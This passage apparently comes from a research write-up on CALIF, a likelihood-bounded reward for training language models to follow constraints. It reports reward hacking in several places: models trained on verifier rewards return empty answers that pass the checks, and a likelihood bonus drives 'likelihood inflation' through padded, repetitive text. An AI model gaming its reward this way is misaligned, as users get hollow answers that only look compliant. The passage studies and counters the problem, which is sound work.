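The KL penalty does take likelihood into account, since the optimal policy under it multiplies the reference policy's probability for a response by a factor that increases with reward. But the reference policy is also conditioned on the constraint, so it may assign a strange answer a higher probability when the prompt contains a strange constraint. The penalty's coefficient in these experiments was also only 0.001, which restrains the policy very little.

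The derivation is looser than it looks. Bayes' rule uses the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every token. A one-token answer with a log-likelihood of −5.9 beats a 100-token explanation that averages −1.5 per token, because the explanation's total is −150. Yoon and colleagues use the average per token instead:

$$\ell(y;x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

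On this measure the explanation scores higher. But the average opens another shortcut, since a long answer can raise it by adding predictable text.

Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly by giving Qwen3-1.7B a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$, at most 0.1, for each response that passed at least one check. The model raised its average log-likelihood from −1.50 to −0.68 by filling its answers with repeated phrases. Answers more than tripled in length, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than with the verifier reward alone. They call this *likelihood inflation*. It isn't very surprising, because the most predictable text is rarely the most useful, and people seldom write the most predictable answer.

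### A region between two reference answers

CALIF therefore rewards a range of likelihoods. Before training, the reference policy writes one answer $y_0$ to the request with its constraints and one answer $y_1$ to the request alone. The program scores both as answers to the request alone, which gives a lower bound $\ell_0$ and an upper bound $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a rollout meets and $\ell$ its average log-likelihood, the reward is

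$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0,\\ v + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[v>0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1,\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1. \end{cases}$$

A rollout below the lower bound fits the request less well than the original model's constrained answer, so it gets no bonus. A rollout above the upper bound is more predictable than the original model's free answer, which suggests inflation, so it loses its entire reward. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the rollout keeps $v$ up to $\ell_1$ and gets zero beyond it.

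With bounds of −1.8 and −1.2 and a bonus of 0.1, an answer that meets every constraint gets a reward of 1.0 at −5.9, 1.1 at −1.5, and 0 at −0.7. The training prompts have at most five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2 and the bonus can't make up for missing one.

Each bound comes from a single sampled answer, so it is partly random. Another free answer from the same model would be above $\ell_1$ half the time. This randomness had little effect. Yoon and colleagues also estimated the bounds from eight answers of each kind, with a narrower and a wider version of the region, and got similar results from both.

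A more serious weakness is that likelihood per token is a poor measure of whether an answer is complete. "Config" is a strange reply to a request for an explanation, so its likelihood should fall below the lower bound. But the empty 17-word answer about photosynthesis is an ordinary sentence on the right subject, so its average likelihood could easily fall inside the region. It would then receive the same reward of 1.1 as the good 30-word explanation.

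### How much the bonus counts

A bonus of 0.1 is small compared with the 1.0 that empty answers earn, but its effect depends on the other rollouts because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The table shows the advantages in two groups of four rollouts, where "inside" and "below" refer to the likelihood region.

| Group | Complies, inside | Complies, below | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inside, two below | 1.00 | −1.00 | – |
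| One inside, one below, two fail | 1.09 | 0.90 | −1.00 |

When all four rollouts comply, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and training suppresses the answers below the region as strongly as if they had failed. The size of the bonus cancels, so a bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages. When two rollouts fail, training encourages the compliant answer below the region almost as much as the one inside it.

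CALIF barely discourages an empty answer that complies on prompts whose constraints the policy rarely meets, but discourages it strongly once most rollouts pass. This probably explains why the results weren't sensitive to the size of the bonus. Yoon and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1.0, and all of them raised compliance without lowering quality. The same arithmetic explains how a direct likelihood bonus worth at most 0.1 could ruin a model's answers.

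### Results with CALIF

In the five controlled comparisons with IF-RLVR, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98% to 34.64%, a gain about 43% as large as IF-RLVR's. Average quality was 4.59, slightly above its starting level.

For prompts where the answer failed the check before training and passed afterward, quality fell by an average of 0.28 points with CALIF and 2.05 points with IF-RLVR. A judge model compared the two methods' answers directly and preferred CALIF's 78% of the time, counting ties as half a win. One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads as a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The IF-RLVR model wrote only the four words with the marks in front of them, while the CALIF model defined all four.

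The next table shows what each part of the reward contributes for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning. It also includes a run that replaced CALIF with a much heavier KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.05 instead of 0.001).

| Reward | Satisfaction | Quality | Log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier only, heavier KL penalty | 23.00 | 3.98 | – | – |
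| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

The lower bound provides most of the protection. Without it, unlikely answers also receive the bonus, and the result is about the same as with the verifier alone. Removing the upper bound had a smaller effect, though likelihood inflated somewhat, answers got longer, and quality fell by half a point.

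CALIF raised compliance by 6.6 points, while the heavier KL penalty raised it by 0.8 with about the same quality. CALIF also worked without a KL penalty, which suggests that its likelihood bounds have an effect that the penalty doesn't.

The benefits extended beyond constraints that programs can check. Yoon and colleagues ran the five models on three benchmarks that use judge models and compared nine scores per model. CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of the 45 comparisons, and IF-RLVR in 14. For Tülu 3 8B, the share of AdvancedIF answers that met every criterion rose from 27.7% to 32.9% with CALIF and to 28.4% with IF-RLVR.

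### Compared with a judge

A judge model can reward quality more directly. Yoon and colleagues tested this by giving the same bonus of 0.1 to responses that met at least one constraint and received an above-average rating from a judge. The judge was the starting model in one version and the stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B in the other.

| Model and source of bonus | Satisfaction | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 |
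| Tülu 3 8B, starting model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B, stronger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, starting model as judge | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, stronger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 |

Training with CALIF produced higher compliance for both Tülu 3 and Qwen3-4B, while training with the stronger judge produced higher quality. The judges had an advantage on quality because they rated rollouts with the same instructions used in the final evaluation. When the judge-rated benchmarks are included, CALIF led on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B.

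However, this comparison was with a small bonus. Nobody has compared CALIF with a stricter rule such as IFDecorator's intent check, which a response must pass to earn any reward. A strict judge would also be more likely to reject the fluent but empty photosynthesis answer.

CALIF uses much less compute than either judge. It needs two saved answers per prompt and at most one extra pass of the reference policy over each rollout. That pass only computes the probabilities of existing text, whereas a judge has to generate a verdict.

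### Less compliance, and only small models

CALIF's smaller gain in compliance is a drawback for developers who care mainly about strict limits. The difference is clearest in the part of ComplexBench that covers output format and length, where IF-RLVR scored higher for four of the five models. For Qwen3-4B without reasoning, CALIF lowered that score slightly, from 55.6 to 54.2.

The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and larger ones could behave differently because the method uses the model's own answers as its standard. Yoon and colleagues assume that the original model already answers the request well. But adding a constraint can still produce an empty reply, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If an empty reply were used as the constrained reference answer, the lower bound would be very low, and other empty replies could receive the bonus.
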